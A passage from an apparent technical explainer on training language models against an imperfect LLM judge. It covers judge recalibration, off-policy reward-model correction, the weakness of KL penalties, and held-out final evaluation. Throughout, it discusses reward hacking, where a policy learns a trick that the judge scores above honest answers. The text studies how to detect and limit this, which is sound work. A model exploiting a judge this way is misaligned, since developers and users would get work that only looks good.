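Correcting the gradient makes sense when labels are cheap or the exploit is already common. When labels are scarce, updating the judge may be a better use of them, because an improved judge scores every later response. Ye and colleagues advise minimizing the variance of a judge's residuals rather than their average square. This advice also suits training, because a constant error has no effect on it. For GRPO, the variance to minimize is that among responses to the same prompt.

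A smaller update is to recalibrate the judge, which Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest doing on about a hundred labeled hard answers. On the hard problems where their judge was overconfident, correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 under the answer key. Recalibrating could widen this gap, but their two-parameter adjustment keeps responses in the same order, so a trick that already scores higher than honest answers would still do so.

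*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to update a reward model without new labels. The paper shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs generally gives the wrong gradient once the policy has changed, even with unlimited data. The method periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy would be likely to write. On a summarization task, a small Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of humans.

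The reweighting probably contributed little. To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, to measure distance from the most recent stage of training instead of the start. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one retrained reward model raised it to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%. These results are not strong enough evidence to rely on old labels in place of new ones.

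In the same comparison, loosening the limit on the policy's movement improved the summaries, so a tight limit can block useful changes. Such a limit is usually a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. It works best against behavior that the reference almost never shows. In the example, raising the trick's share from 5% to 50% without changing anything else gives a KL divergence of only 0.83. With a penalty weight of 0.05, this subtracts 0.04 from the policy's reward, while its average judge score rises by 0.19. The penalty would have to be several times stronger to outweigh that gain, and it would then also discourage useful changes.

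Stopping is the right choice if judge scores keep rising while the expert-corrected rate doesn't. With only 200 labels per checkpoint, though, a slow improvement in the corrected rate can go undetected. If each batch of labels costs more than the likely improvement is worth, the developer can stop without finding out whether the rate is still rising.

### A separate sample for the final evaluation

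Expert labels used in training can't also give an unbiased final estimate. The residual term discourages the mistakes the experts caught, but similar mistakes on other prompts may remain.

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also overstates its quality, as with rewritten prompts, even if training never used the labels. If the 20 checkpoints in the schedule above were equally good, the chosen one would score about 0.06 above its true rate, and its ordinary 95% interval would contain that rate only about 60% of the time.

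The developer should therefore set aside prompts before training and not use them until it has made its final choice of checkpoint. The chosen policy then answers these prompts, the judge scores the answers, and experts label a random 200 of them. This adds 5% to the 4,000 labels already collected. If a disappointing result leads the developer to resume training or switch to another checkpoint, it has used the sample for selection, and the next final estimate requires new prompts and labels.
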